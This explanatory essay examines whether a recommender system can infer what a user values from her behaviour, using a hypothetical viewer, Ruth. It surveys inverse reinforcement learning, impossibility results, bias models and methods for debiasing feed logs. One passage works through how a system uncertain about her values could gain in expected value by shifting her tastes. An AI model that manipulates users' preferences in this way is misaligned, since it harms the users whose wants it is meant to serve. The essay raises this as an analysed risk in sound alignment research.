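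Sobel also objects that an adviser used to a perfect life might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Crazy88 and the co-author doubt that a parliament avoids this. Yudkowsky traces the reaction to the human habit of feeling losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. He argues that any coherent extrapolation would have to remove that habit anyway, because it makes preferences inconsistent. Another commenter thinks the adviser would instead recommend improving the ordinary person's life.

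Agreement among versions of Ruth is useful only if they don't all share the same distortion. In the third row of the table, both orders of learning led to clips because both began after three years on the app. A parliament could correct for this by including versions from before she joined. Suppose she has been an adult for seventeen years, experience changes her slowly, and each year supplies one member. The fourteen members from before she joined would prefer books, and the three from after would prefer clips. If the designer could reconstruct her only from the years in the app's log, all the members would prefer clips, and their agreement would reflect the feed's influence.

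## Why behaviour alone cannot fix what a person values

Before a system can work out what an informed Ruth would want, it has to find out what the actual Ruth wants, usually by inferring it from what she does. The standard machine learning method for this is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each action, and the computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function.

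Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000. According to a 2026 review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they hoped that solving it would help to model how people and animals learn, and would supply reward functions for machines that must perform a task well. A reward function can apply in situations that nobody has observed. If Ruth walks to work along the river, knowing that she values quiet might help predict what she would do in another city, while knowing only her route would not.

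Inferring the reward function requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. One common assumption is that people act optimally. Another, called *Boltzmann rationality*, is that they choose better actions more often:

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(β *Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action *a*, and β again measures how reliably she chooses. If Ruth picks clips four times as often as articles and β is 1, clips are worth ln 4 (about 1.4) more to her than articles.

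Even when the assumption is correct, unlimited behavioural data would fix the reward function only up to a "shaping" term, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. For example, we could add 2 units of reward whenever Ruth opens the app and subtract 2 whenever she closes it. If we ignore discounting, every evening on which she does both has the same total as before, so her behaviour should not change. This ambiguity does little harm while her circumstances stay the same, because it doesn't affect how her evenings rank.

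### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming how wants lead to actions. They call the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour her *planner*, whether or not it is rational. Given a reward function *R*, a planner *p* returns a *policy* π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. They proved that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

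The proof takes one line. Let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

Several quite different planners can explain the same behaviour. Some are realistic, so the problem remains even though nobody thinks people work the way they do in the proof. Suppose it is eleven at night and Ruth can watch the next clip, open an article or put the phone down. The table shows four ways to interpret her behaviour, with invented values.

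| Reading | Clip | Article | Stop | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values clips and plans well | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Dislikes clips and plans perversely | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Values nothing and acts by reflex | 0 | 0 | 0 | Watches the next clip whatever the values |
| Prefers articles and acts on impulse | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | Takes whatever needs the least effort |

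She watches the clip in every row. But a system designed to serve her would show her clips if she values them and withhold them if she dislikes them. If she prefers articles, it would offer those and make clips harder to reach. If she values nothing, it wouldn't matter what the system did.

More observation would not settle what Ruth values, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows her whole policy. Suppose she stops after half an hour whenever autoplay is off. That fits the impulsive reading, since stopping then takes the least effort. But she might also value clips only when they play without a break, or have a reflex that works only when a clip starts by itself. The theorem also applies to her survey answers, because answering is behaviour. If she says she prefers articles, she may want them, or she may be saying whatever sounds respectable.

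Armstrong and Mindermann also describe how badly a system could do if it made no assumptions about the planner. The *regret* of a plan is the best total reward available minus the total the plan earns. They use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show that, whatever plan the system follows, some reward function gives that plan at least half the largest regret any plan could have.

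The reason is that a plan's regret under *R* and its regret under −*R* always add up to the gap between the best and worst totals under *R*. At least one of them must therefore be half the gap or more, and we can choose the *R* with the widest gap. Suppose an evening of clips and an evening of articles can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ruth. A system that always shows clips risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no system can guarantee less. With no assumptions about Ruth, her entire log therefore gives the system no better guarantee than a coin toss. (This is a worst case, so it doesn't tell us how well the system would usually do.)

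### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. We might hope that this would rule out reflexes and perverse planning. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then argue as follows:

1. If a planner and a reward function together explain Ruth's behaviour, a program can produce her policy by applying one to the other. This takes few extra instructions, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy.
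2. Given a program for her policy, a few more instructions produce a pair that explains it. One such pair combines a planner that always returns the policy with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These *degenerate* pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

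Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's policy is 10,000 bits long, and each of the conversions above takes 100 bits. Then no explanation can be shorter than 9,900 bits, and the explanation that she values nothing is at most 10,100 bits long. If a realistic account of her wants and weaknesses takes 12,000 bits, a preference for simplicity favours the explanation that she values nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are longer. A realistic account has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Some of that detail is needed just to predict behaviour, so it would already be in the 10,000 bits. But judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and people, and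 even with the order of the questions. An account that separates Ruth's wants from her errors must therefore contain some information about whoever is judging her. I find the conjecture plausible, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure the difference in length.

Reversing the signs is a problem even if the conjecture is false. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then acts as *p* would. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Every sensible account of Ruth therefore has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer. If the sensible account values articles at 0.8 and clips at 0.3, its opposite values them at −0.8 and −0.3. A system that adopted the opposite account would aim for whatever the sensible one ranks lowest.

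These results depend on the programming language in which we measure length. Someone could design a language in which the right account of Ruth is the single symbol 0. The length of the shortest program for an account differs between any two languages by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which basic steps, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, take few instructions. A language with short words for "tired" and "tempted" might favour the realistic account, but only because its designer had built a view of human nature into it. To rule out the opposite account, the language would also have to make reversing a sign take many instructions.

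Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't rule out the interpretation that Ruth values nothing, because a reward function of zero is as simple as possible. If the planner and reward function must be equally complex, an observer can still use one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

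### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't establish these beliefs. One example is that people rarely plan to get the opposite of what they want. Another is that Ruth's choices show more about her values when no clip is playing. Kleinberg and colleagues made such an assumption when they treated the forward-looking process as the guide to what users value.

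The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and often agree. They must therefore share some normative assumptions.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can sometimes help distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. Both motives lead her to call, even though one is a reason to win and the other a reason to lose.

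If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know that each part of the program did what its name suggested. With a human brain, we would have to work out what each part represents before using it as evidence.

The same formalism applies to the question of whether a feed changes what people want. Suppose Ruth chooses articles when she is off the feed and restoration videos when she is on it. She may plan well in both places but value different things in each, or she may value articles throughout while the feed interferes with her planning. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so observing her on and off the feed can't show whether it created a preference or triggered a lapse unless we add an assumption about her planning.

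Uncertainty about which account is right can give a system a reason to influence her. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 6 on either account, while influencing her is worth 10 if her new taste is a real value and 5.9 if it isn't. A system that gives the new taste a 10 per cent chance of being a real value will choose to influence her, because the expected value of doing so is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 6.31, which is more than 6.

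### Inferring errors along with preferences

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to describe the mistakes people are likely to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. They mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still infer the wrong values.

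In their model, a person divides the value of a reward that is *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures her impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. A *naive* person doesn't foresee that she will prefer the $100 when day 30 comes, while a *sophisticated* person foresees this and avoids the temptation if she can.

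Evans and colleagues simulated people walking through a small town to find lunch. One heads for a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee the temptation, she must value the café more than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut shop when she passes it. Another person avoids the donut shop by taking a longer route to the café. She may be sophisticated, meaning she foresees the temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

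They then gave their program three trips by one person, two ending with donuts and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, whereas a model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. Of fifty people shown the same trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would reach the program's conclusion, but it suggests that many don't simply count visits.

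Ruth's time limit resembles the longer route to the café, so a program of this kind could infer that she prefers to stop after half an hour, even though she watches forty clips most nights. It could do so because Evans and colleagues left perverse and reflexive planners out of the model and treated each option's undiscounted value as the person's preference. That second assumption favours her long-run self. Comparing the program with human judges can't show that the assumption is correct, because the judges may share it. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a different standard of comparison.

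A person's bias, if we know it, can even make her preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan routes through a grid, and used it to infer which squares they valued. They assumed that each person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans fairly well or that the observer already knows their rewards on some tasks. To test each method, they planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured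 what share of the maximum true reward that route earned. The table gives averages over twelve kinds of simulated person.

| Model of the person's planning | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a good planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, without that start | 2.6% |

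The last row shows the planner-reward problem in practice. When the network did not start from a good planner, it inferred almost useless rewards but predicted people's actions better. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from a good planner. A platform that chose between two such models by how well they predicted clicks would pick the one that had learned almost nothing about what its users value.

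Shah and colleagues are cautious about their method because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planner that assumed near-perfect rationality recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9 per cent. But the exact planner recovered only 8.7 per cent when the person chose with Boltzmann noise. All these tests used simulated people and simple grids.

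To apply the method to Ruth, a system would need tasks where it already knows what she wants, such as looking up a train home. It could learn how tiredness affects her searches and then allow for tiredness when interpreting how she uses her feed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between wants and behaviour from cases with known rewards. But people may have different biases on different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike a search for a train, the feed has no natural end, so Ruth's mistakes when searching may reveal little about her mistakes when scrolling.

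### When the model of the person is wrong

Any model of how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. If the model assumes that people act optimally, any departure from that assumption can lead to wrong inferences. An observer who instead assumes Boltzmann rationality can identify the best course of action even if that assumption is wrong, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. But to recover the person's ranking of all possible policies, the observer must be right about everything except the parameter β.

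Suppose again that Ruth chooses clips four times as often as articles. Raising β from 1 to 2 shrinks the inferred lead of clips over articles from 1.4 to 0.7 but doesn't reverse it. If she actually prefers articles and gives in to clips four times out of five, the model ranks the two wrongly, and more data will only increase its confidence in that ranking.

The standard models also lose their guarantees if the observer is wrong about how actions lead to results or how much the person discounts the future. Suppose another half-hour of clips gives Ruth 4 units of fun now, and stopping would give her some benefit tomorrow. She keeps watching. If she gives tomorrow half the weight of today, her choice shows only that the benefit is worth less than 8 units. A designer who thinks she gives tomorrow 0.9 of the weight will conclude that the benefit is worth less than about 4.4. If it is actually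 worth 6, he has ruled out the right answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that most models of behaviour should be sensitive to such errors.

The 2022 analysis could not distinguish small errors in the inferred reward function from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) used a distance from Skalse and others (2023) that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They found that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. This result does not show how often such errors happen, and an observer who can rule out many reward functions in advance may do better. For example, Skalse and Abate noted in their earlier paper that a wrong discount rate need not matter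 if only a single event carries any reward.

An observer may also be wrong about what the person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much of an agent's model of the world cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Ruth may watch another clip because she enjoys it or because she thinks it is earlier than it is.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. It considers someone who is still finding out which films she likes. If her average regret shrinks towards zero as she learns, an observer can identify her best option well enough by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values each option. If she settles on thrillers, for instance, her choices may no longer show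 how she would compare comedies with westerns. The observer can estimate her values if she keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise and her estimates of what she likes become accurate.

Both results assume that Ruth has fixed tastes to discover. If she settles on clips after three years, she may have learned that she likes them, or the feed may have changed her tastes. A system that assumed she most wants whatever she chose last would also behave much like the feed she already has.

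*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines behaviour from several people, none of whom needs to act optimally. The designer states how far each person's behaviour might fall short of optimal. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits, so including more people can only narrow the set.

We could treat Ruth at night and Ruth on Saturday morning as two such people. Suppose she chooses clips at night and articles in the morning, and the designer assumes that her choice is at most 5 points worse than the best option at night and at most 1 point worse in the morning. Then articles may be worth anything from 1 point less than clips to 5 points more. If he instead assumes an error of at most 1 point at night, he rules out articles being worth 4 points more. So the result depends on how bad he thinks her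 late-night choices might be. He also needs another rule to choose among the remaining reward functions, because even with suitable limits they can include ones that value everything equally.

### How far shared assumptions go

A practical engineer might reply, with good reason, that modest, widely shared assumptions are enough. Nobody who knew Ruth would think that she hated clips and planned perversely, or that she valued nothing. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, starting from a good planner raised the score from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent. When someone is driving to work or looking for a train, their goal is usually clear and their mistakes small, so assuming that they act fairly sensibly should work well.

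The reply is much less convincing for a feed. The assumption that Ruth mostly does what suits her excludes the absurd readings, but it also favours the reading that she values clips over the reading that she prefers articles and watches clips on impulse. A designer most needs to tell these two readings apart. The assumption is also least reliable here, because an engagement-optimised feed learns to show whatever keeps her watching, whether she values it or merely fails to stop. Stronger assumptions could separate the two readings, but people don't all share them. Even in the simple case of the café and the donut shop, the judges were almost evenly divided.

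Part of the disagreement about Ruth is about facts, such as whether she knows how long she has been watching. But she might know this, start every clip herself and still regret it in the morning. A designer would then have to decide how much weight to give her enjoyment at night and her regret the next day, and he could not settle that by collecting a longer log of her behaviour.

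## Removing the feed's influence from the data

Even after a designer has decided how to weigh Ruth's enjoyment at night against her regret the next day, he has to work from the log of an engagement-optimised feed. The feed distorts this evidence by determining which items Ruth can respond to and by affecting how she responds to them. Researchers have made more progress in correcting for what people could see than for how the feed affected their responses.

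### Weighting by the chance of being shown

Suppose a feed shows Ruth 900 clips and 100 articles in one month, and she watches 270 of the clips and reads 40 of the articles. She opened 40 per cent of the articles and only 30 per cent of the clips, so by rate she prefers articles. Her totals favour clips by almost seven to one, mainly because the feed showed her nine times as many of them.

This is *exposure bias*, and the usual remedy is to give more weight to responses that had little chance of entering the log. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted it from medical and survey statistics. They define an item's *propensity* as the probability that the log contains the person's response to it. For a single user and *N* items, the formula is

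*estimated average response* = (1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*, summed over the items in the log

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if she opened item *i* and 0 if she didn't, and *pᵢ* is the item's propensity. An item with a propensity of 0.1 gets into the log one time in ten, so counting it ten times makes up for the nine times it would be missing. If the propensities are right and none is zero, the estimate is correct on average.

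Suppose the app holds 1,000 clips and 1,000 articles, and each clip has a propensity of 0.9 and each article 0.1. Ruth's 270 watches then count as 300 and her 40 reads as 400, which are the numbers we would expect if the app had shown her everything. So far this only repeats what we learned from the rates.

But a feed picks the articles Ruth is most likely to open, not a random sample, so her 40 per cent may be a poor guide to the rest. The table splits the same 100 articles into two groups.

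| Items | In the app | Shown | Opened | Estimate if all were shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 1,000 | 900 | 270 | 300 |
| Articles about her town | 100 | 80 | 36 | 45 |
| Other articles | 900 | 20 | 4 | 180 |

Now the estimate for articles is 225 out of 1,000, and clips are ahead again. However, 180 of those 225 reads come from four articles that Ruth opened, each counted 45 times. If she had opened six of those twenty articles, the total would be 315 and articles would lead. Schnabel and colleagues describe this as accepting more variance in exchange for an unbiased estimate. They suggest that overstating very small propensities can be worthwhile, because it makes the estimate less variable, though it introduces some bias.

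The propensities also have to be roughly right. If the designer believed that the other articles were twice as likely to appear as they really were, he would count 90 reads instead of 180. A platform that adds controlled randomness to its ranking knows the propensities. When people search for items themselves, the designer has to estimate the propensities, for example from the characteristics of users and items. That works only if those characteristics capture whatever links seeing an item with liking it. Schnabel and colleagues mention a friend's recommendation as something the system may not observe. If Ruth's brother sends her only the articles he knows she'll love, articles of that kind will look better in the log than they are.

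They tested the method on music ratings from Yahoo. They trained one model with the weights and one without on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users had picked themselves, then checked the predictions against ratings of songs picked at random. Weighting cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller set of ratings of coats in a mock online shop, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. In the Yahoo test, the researchers needed some of the random ratings to estimate the propensities, so the correction depended partly on data that was already free of selection bias.

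*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to adjust a model trained on a large biased set. The paper notes that unbiased ratings are costly and few. Collecting them requires users who came for something good to sit through items that nobody chose for them.

Weighting cannot correct for items that the feed never shows. If the app also holds 500 podcasts with a propensity of zero, they add nothing to the sum, whether Ruth would have loved or hated them, and another three years of logs would not change that. The designer could guess from what similar users did, but he would be relying on his model of similarity instead of Ruth's behaviour. This is a serious limit for feeds, because a system that always shows the highest-scoring items gives everything else a propensity of zero on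 that occasion.

### Subtracting the recommender from the ratings

A researcher with an old table of ratings may have no record of what the system showed anyone. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove a recommender's influence from such a table using only the ratings themselves. They start from the equation

*observed ratings* = *true ratings* + *recommender-induced ratings*

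One equation with two unknowns has endless solutions, and they say plainly that the problem is impossible without strong assumptions. They make five:

1. The recommender works by finding items similar to those a user has already rated, and its suggestions feed into later ratings, which it uses in turn.
2. A single probability for each round can stand in for the unknown pattern of which suggestions people accepted.
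3. The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. Its influence shrinks from one round to the next as the powers of one constant, α, which lies between 0 and 1.
5. The influence is weak enough for the sum of all the rounds to stay finite.

The method then splits the table of ratings into patterns of taste. One pattern might be that people who like restoration videos also like woodworking. Each pattern has a strength, called its *singular value*. Under the five assumptions, the recommender leaves the patterns as they are but exaggerates their strengths. A pattern with true strength σ gains ασ² of its own strength in the first round, α²σ⁴ in the next, and so on, which adds up to

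σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²)

Solving for the true strength gives the formula in the paper:

σ_true = −1/(2α σ_obs) + √(1/(4α² σ_obs²) + 1/α)

If α is 1, an observed strength of 2 corresponds to a true strength of −0.25 + √1.0625, or about 0.78, and an observed strength of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.41. The correction reduces the ratio between the two strengths from four to less than two. It never changes which pattern is strongest, and it can't reveal a taste that had no effect on the ratings.

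The answer depends on α, which can't be determined from the ratings. With α at 0.5, the observed strength of 2 becomes 1 instead of 0.78. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 in all their tests on real data because that value separates affected ratings from unaffected ones most clearly. They did not measure how strongly any recommender had influenced its users.

They then compared the observed and corrected ratings for each item. They took the rating to be the user's own if the two agreed, and flagged it as affected if the two differed. The table gives the share of ratings they flagged in some of their data sets.

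| Data | Source of influence | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester-1 (jokes) | No recommender | 0.05 |
| MusicLab, weak condition | Download counts hidden | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, strong condition | Download counts shown | 0.15 |
| Netflix | Recommender running | 0.27 |
| MovieLens-100K | Recommender running | 0.28 |
| MovieLens-10M | Recommender running for longer | 0.38 |

Encouragingly, the method flagged few ratings where there was no recommender, and more in the MusicLab condition where people could see what others had downloaded. In the Netflix data, the first season scored higher than the second for 31 of 40 television series, as we would expect if recommendations introduce people to a series that they then follow unprompted.

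The sizes of the scores are less reliable. The data sets differ in many ways besides their recommenders, and Sinha and colleagues were surprised to find higher scores for reviews of beer and wine than for reviews of food. They guess that features such as a wine's age affect everyone's ratings in similar ways. If so, the score partly measures tastes that people share for reasons unrelated to the recommender. They also infer from Netflix's lower score that its recommender matched people's true tastes better than MovieLens's did, but Netflix's recommender may simply have influenced people less.

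They caution that the table of true ratings is a "convenient fiction", an idealised version of the data that no recommender has influenced, though it still includes the effects of advertisements and friends. They also assume that the recommender's effects are small compared with people's own tastes, or limited to a short period. That is reasonable for someone who rates a film now and then, but much less so for Ruth, whose app has picked nearly every clip she has watched for three years.

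### Correcting each round of training

A platform, unlike an outside researcher, can record how likely it was to show each item. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses these probabilities to correct the data every time the system retrains. In the paper's example of what goes wrong without the correction, one person likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance the system shows both a drama, and both rate it highly. It then shows them more dramas, gets more high ratings, and treats their tastes as identical.

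They draw the process as a chain of causes. The system's estimate of people's tastes affects what it recommends, the recommendations affect the responses, and the responses affect the next estimate. In this picture, past responses can influence what the system shows next only through its latest estimate. It is therefore enough to weight each response by

1 / *P*(*item shown* | *the system's latest estimate of tastes*)

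If the system gave a news report a 4 per cent chance of appearing on Tuesday, Ruth's response to it counts 25 times. Schnabel and colleagues often had to estimate these probabilities, called propensities, from outside the system, but the platform can calculate them.

Simple weighting of this kind requires every possible set of recommendations to have some chance of appearing in every round. Feeds break that condition constantly, for instance by never showing the same post twice. The full method needs each item to have some chance of reaching each user in at least one round, and fills the gaps with responses from the rounds where it did. In exchange, it relies on three further assumptions:

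- The chain of causes is correct, so nothing else affects both what the system shows and how people respond.
- Showing one item doesn't change the response to another item, or another user's response, in the same round.
- A person responds to a given item in the same way whenever she sees it.

All three are doubtful for Ruth's feed. If the app shows more clips late at night, when she is also more likely to watch them, the hour affects both exposure and response. She may open a news report when it appears alone and ignore it when there is a clip beside it. Her response to restoration videos has also changed, possibly because the feed changed what she wants. Krauth and colleagues point out that a designer can add a model of how tastes change over time. That would let the system follow Ruth's new taste, but it wouldn't show how much of the change came from the feed.

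All the tests used simulated users. In a benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the method had an average squared error of 1.82, a modest improvement of about 9 per cent on the 2.00 without correction. The best earlier correction had an error of 1.90. In two other simulations, a model that learned from randomly chosen items was still more accurate in most comparisons, so the weights recovered only part of the benefit of random exposure.

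The method also made different users' recommendations less alike in one simulation and more alike in the other, where learning from random items had the same effect. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback is not always the reason a system shows everyone the same things.

Work on these methods has continued, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews them systematically. Most research has examined how feedback loops spread errors, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a loop produced a correction. So a designer can't assume that each round of retraining moves the estimate further from what people want.

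### Users who try to teach the feed

Ruth knows that the feed learns from her, so her response to an item can depend on what she expects the feed to show her next. The corrections so far ignore this. Suppose a video of a sneezing panda would be worth 2 to her, but she expects that watching it will bring ten more animal videos, each worth 0.3 less to her than what she would otherwise have seen. The total loss of 3 outweighs the 2 she would gain, so she scrolls past a video she would have enjoyed. In the log, this looks like a lack of interest in pandas. Weighting by exposure can't correct the error, because the feed did show her the video.

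Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave like this. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone heard songs in random order, so no real algorithm could affect the results, and only the instructions differed. The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the main five-minute session, they also told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing about the weighting.

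Participants who thought that likes mattered most pressed "like" or "dislike" on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Some of this difference may be obedience, since telling people that a system tracks their likes can sound like a request for likes. The promise of recommendations is better evidence because it didn't mention any particular action. It led people to press "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times, to skip about three more songs within the first five seconds, and to spend less time on each song. They seem to have used the session to inform the system rather than to enjoy the music.

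This shows that behaviour depends on what people believe about the algorithm, but not that the behaviour is misleading. Someone who presses "like" more often on songs she likes is giving the system better information. Clearer cases of misleading behaviour come from a survey after the experiment. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Another doesn't press "like" on some songs they enjoy, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. A third leaves videos playing in an empty room so that YouTube can't work out what they want. Others keep separate accounts or browse privately, which removes some of their interests from the record.

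About 47 per cent of participants described doing something of this kind on their own apps. The figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, the results varied widely between sessions, and the question suggested examples. The researchers also told participants in the experiment how the system worked, whereas most users have to guess. Still, even if only a tenth of users did this, it would cause problems for anyone who treats each tap as an opinion of the item.

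Behaviour is hardest to interpret when a platform compares two algorithms. Cen and colleagues describe a case in which a new algorithm gets more likes than the old one. The extra likes could mean that people prefer the new algorithm, which is the usual conclusion, or that they dislike their recommendations and are pressing "like" more often to steer the system elsewhere. To tell which is true, the platform has to assume something about how people's wants and beliefs lead to their actions, and it can't derive that assumption from behaviour alone.

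### What it costs to steer

Teaching the feed also takes effort and self-control. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) worked out how far ahead a user must look for the effort to be worthwhile. The model uses the two decision processes from Kleinberg and colleagues. The forward-looking process determines whether the user engages with an item, and the impulsive process determines for how long. The feed maximises total engagement and updates its estimate of what kind of user it is serving.

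Suppose a feed offers only clips and articles. Everyone spends longer on clips, but Ruth gets more value from articles, while other users get more from clips. If users like Ruth are common enough, she can steer the feed towards articles while giving up little or nothing. Otherwise the feed starts with clips, and she has to refuse one to show that she prefers articles. One refusal is enough in the model, because users who prefer clips never refuse them.

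Let γ be the weight Ruth gives to each recommendation relative to the one before it, so that her *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ) recommendations. If a clip is worth *r*(clip) and an article *r*(article), accepting clips forever is worth *r*(clip)/(1 − γ) to her. Refusing the first and getting articles from then on is worth γ*r*(article)/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if

*effective horizon* > *r*(article) / (*r*(article) − *r*(clip))

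If an article is worth 3 to her and a clip 2, she must look more than three recommendations ahead to have a reason to refuse the clip. If the clip is worth 2.8, she must look more than fifteen ahead, because refusing it loses her 2.8 now and gains her only 0.2 each time afterwards. If she doesn't look that far ahead, she accepts every clip, and the feed keeps showing them.

This means that a short-sighted user who prefers articles makes the same choices as a user who prefers clips. Both engage with every clip and never see an article. Ruth, impatient at eleven at night, might therefore seem to prefer clips even if she would have been patient enough to refuse them when she set the time limit.

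A small cost can make steering easier. Suppose the app adds a button that does nothing except show disinterest, and pressing it costs Ruth 0.1 in effort. She no longer has to turn down every clip to make her preference clear, because users who like clips have no reason to press the button. The threshold becomes

(*r*(article) − *k* × *r*(clip) + *c*) / (*r*(article) − *r*(clip))

where *c* is the cost of pressing and *k* is the time an article holds her divided by the time a clip does. With values of 3 and 2.8, and clips that hold her twice as long as articles, the threshold falls from 15 recommendations to 8.5.

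These results are purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves. Real users are often unsure of both, so steering is probably harder than in the model. For example, Ruth might refuse several clips, see no change, and give up.

### What a corrected log would contain

If all these corrections worked, the designer would know how Ruth would respond to every item in the app without a recommender selecting what she saw and without her trying to influence one. In the earlier example, he would know that she would open 30 per cent of the clips and 22.5 per cent of the articles. That would be valuable, since it would stop the system from inferring that she dislikes articles merely because it rarely showed her any.

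A log corrected for the feed's influence would still only record Ruth's behaviour. She can be just as tired when clips are chosen at random as when they are ranked, and one clip can lead her to watch the next either way. She might stop after half an hour if she had better options and a limit that held, but the log can't show this because she had neither. It also doesn't show what she would want if she understood how the clips affected her sleep. If three years on the app have changed her tastes, removing the recommender's influence from tonight's data doesn't undo that change.

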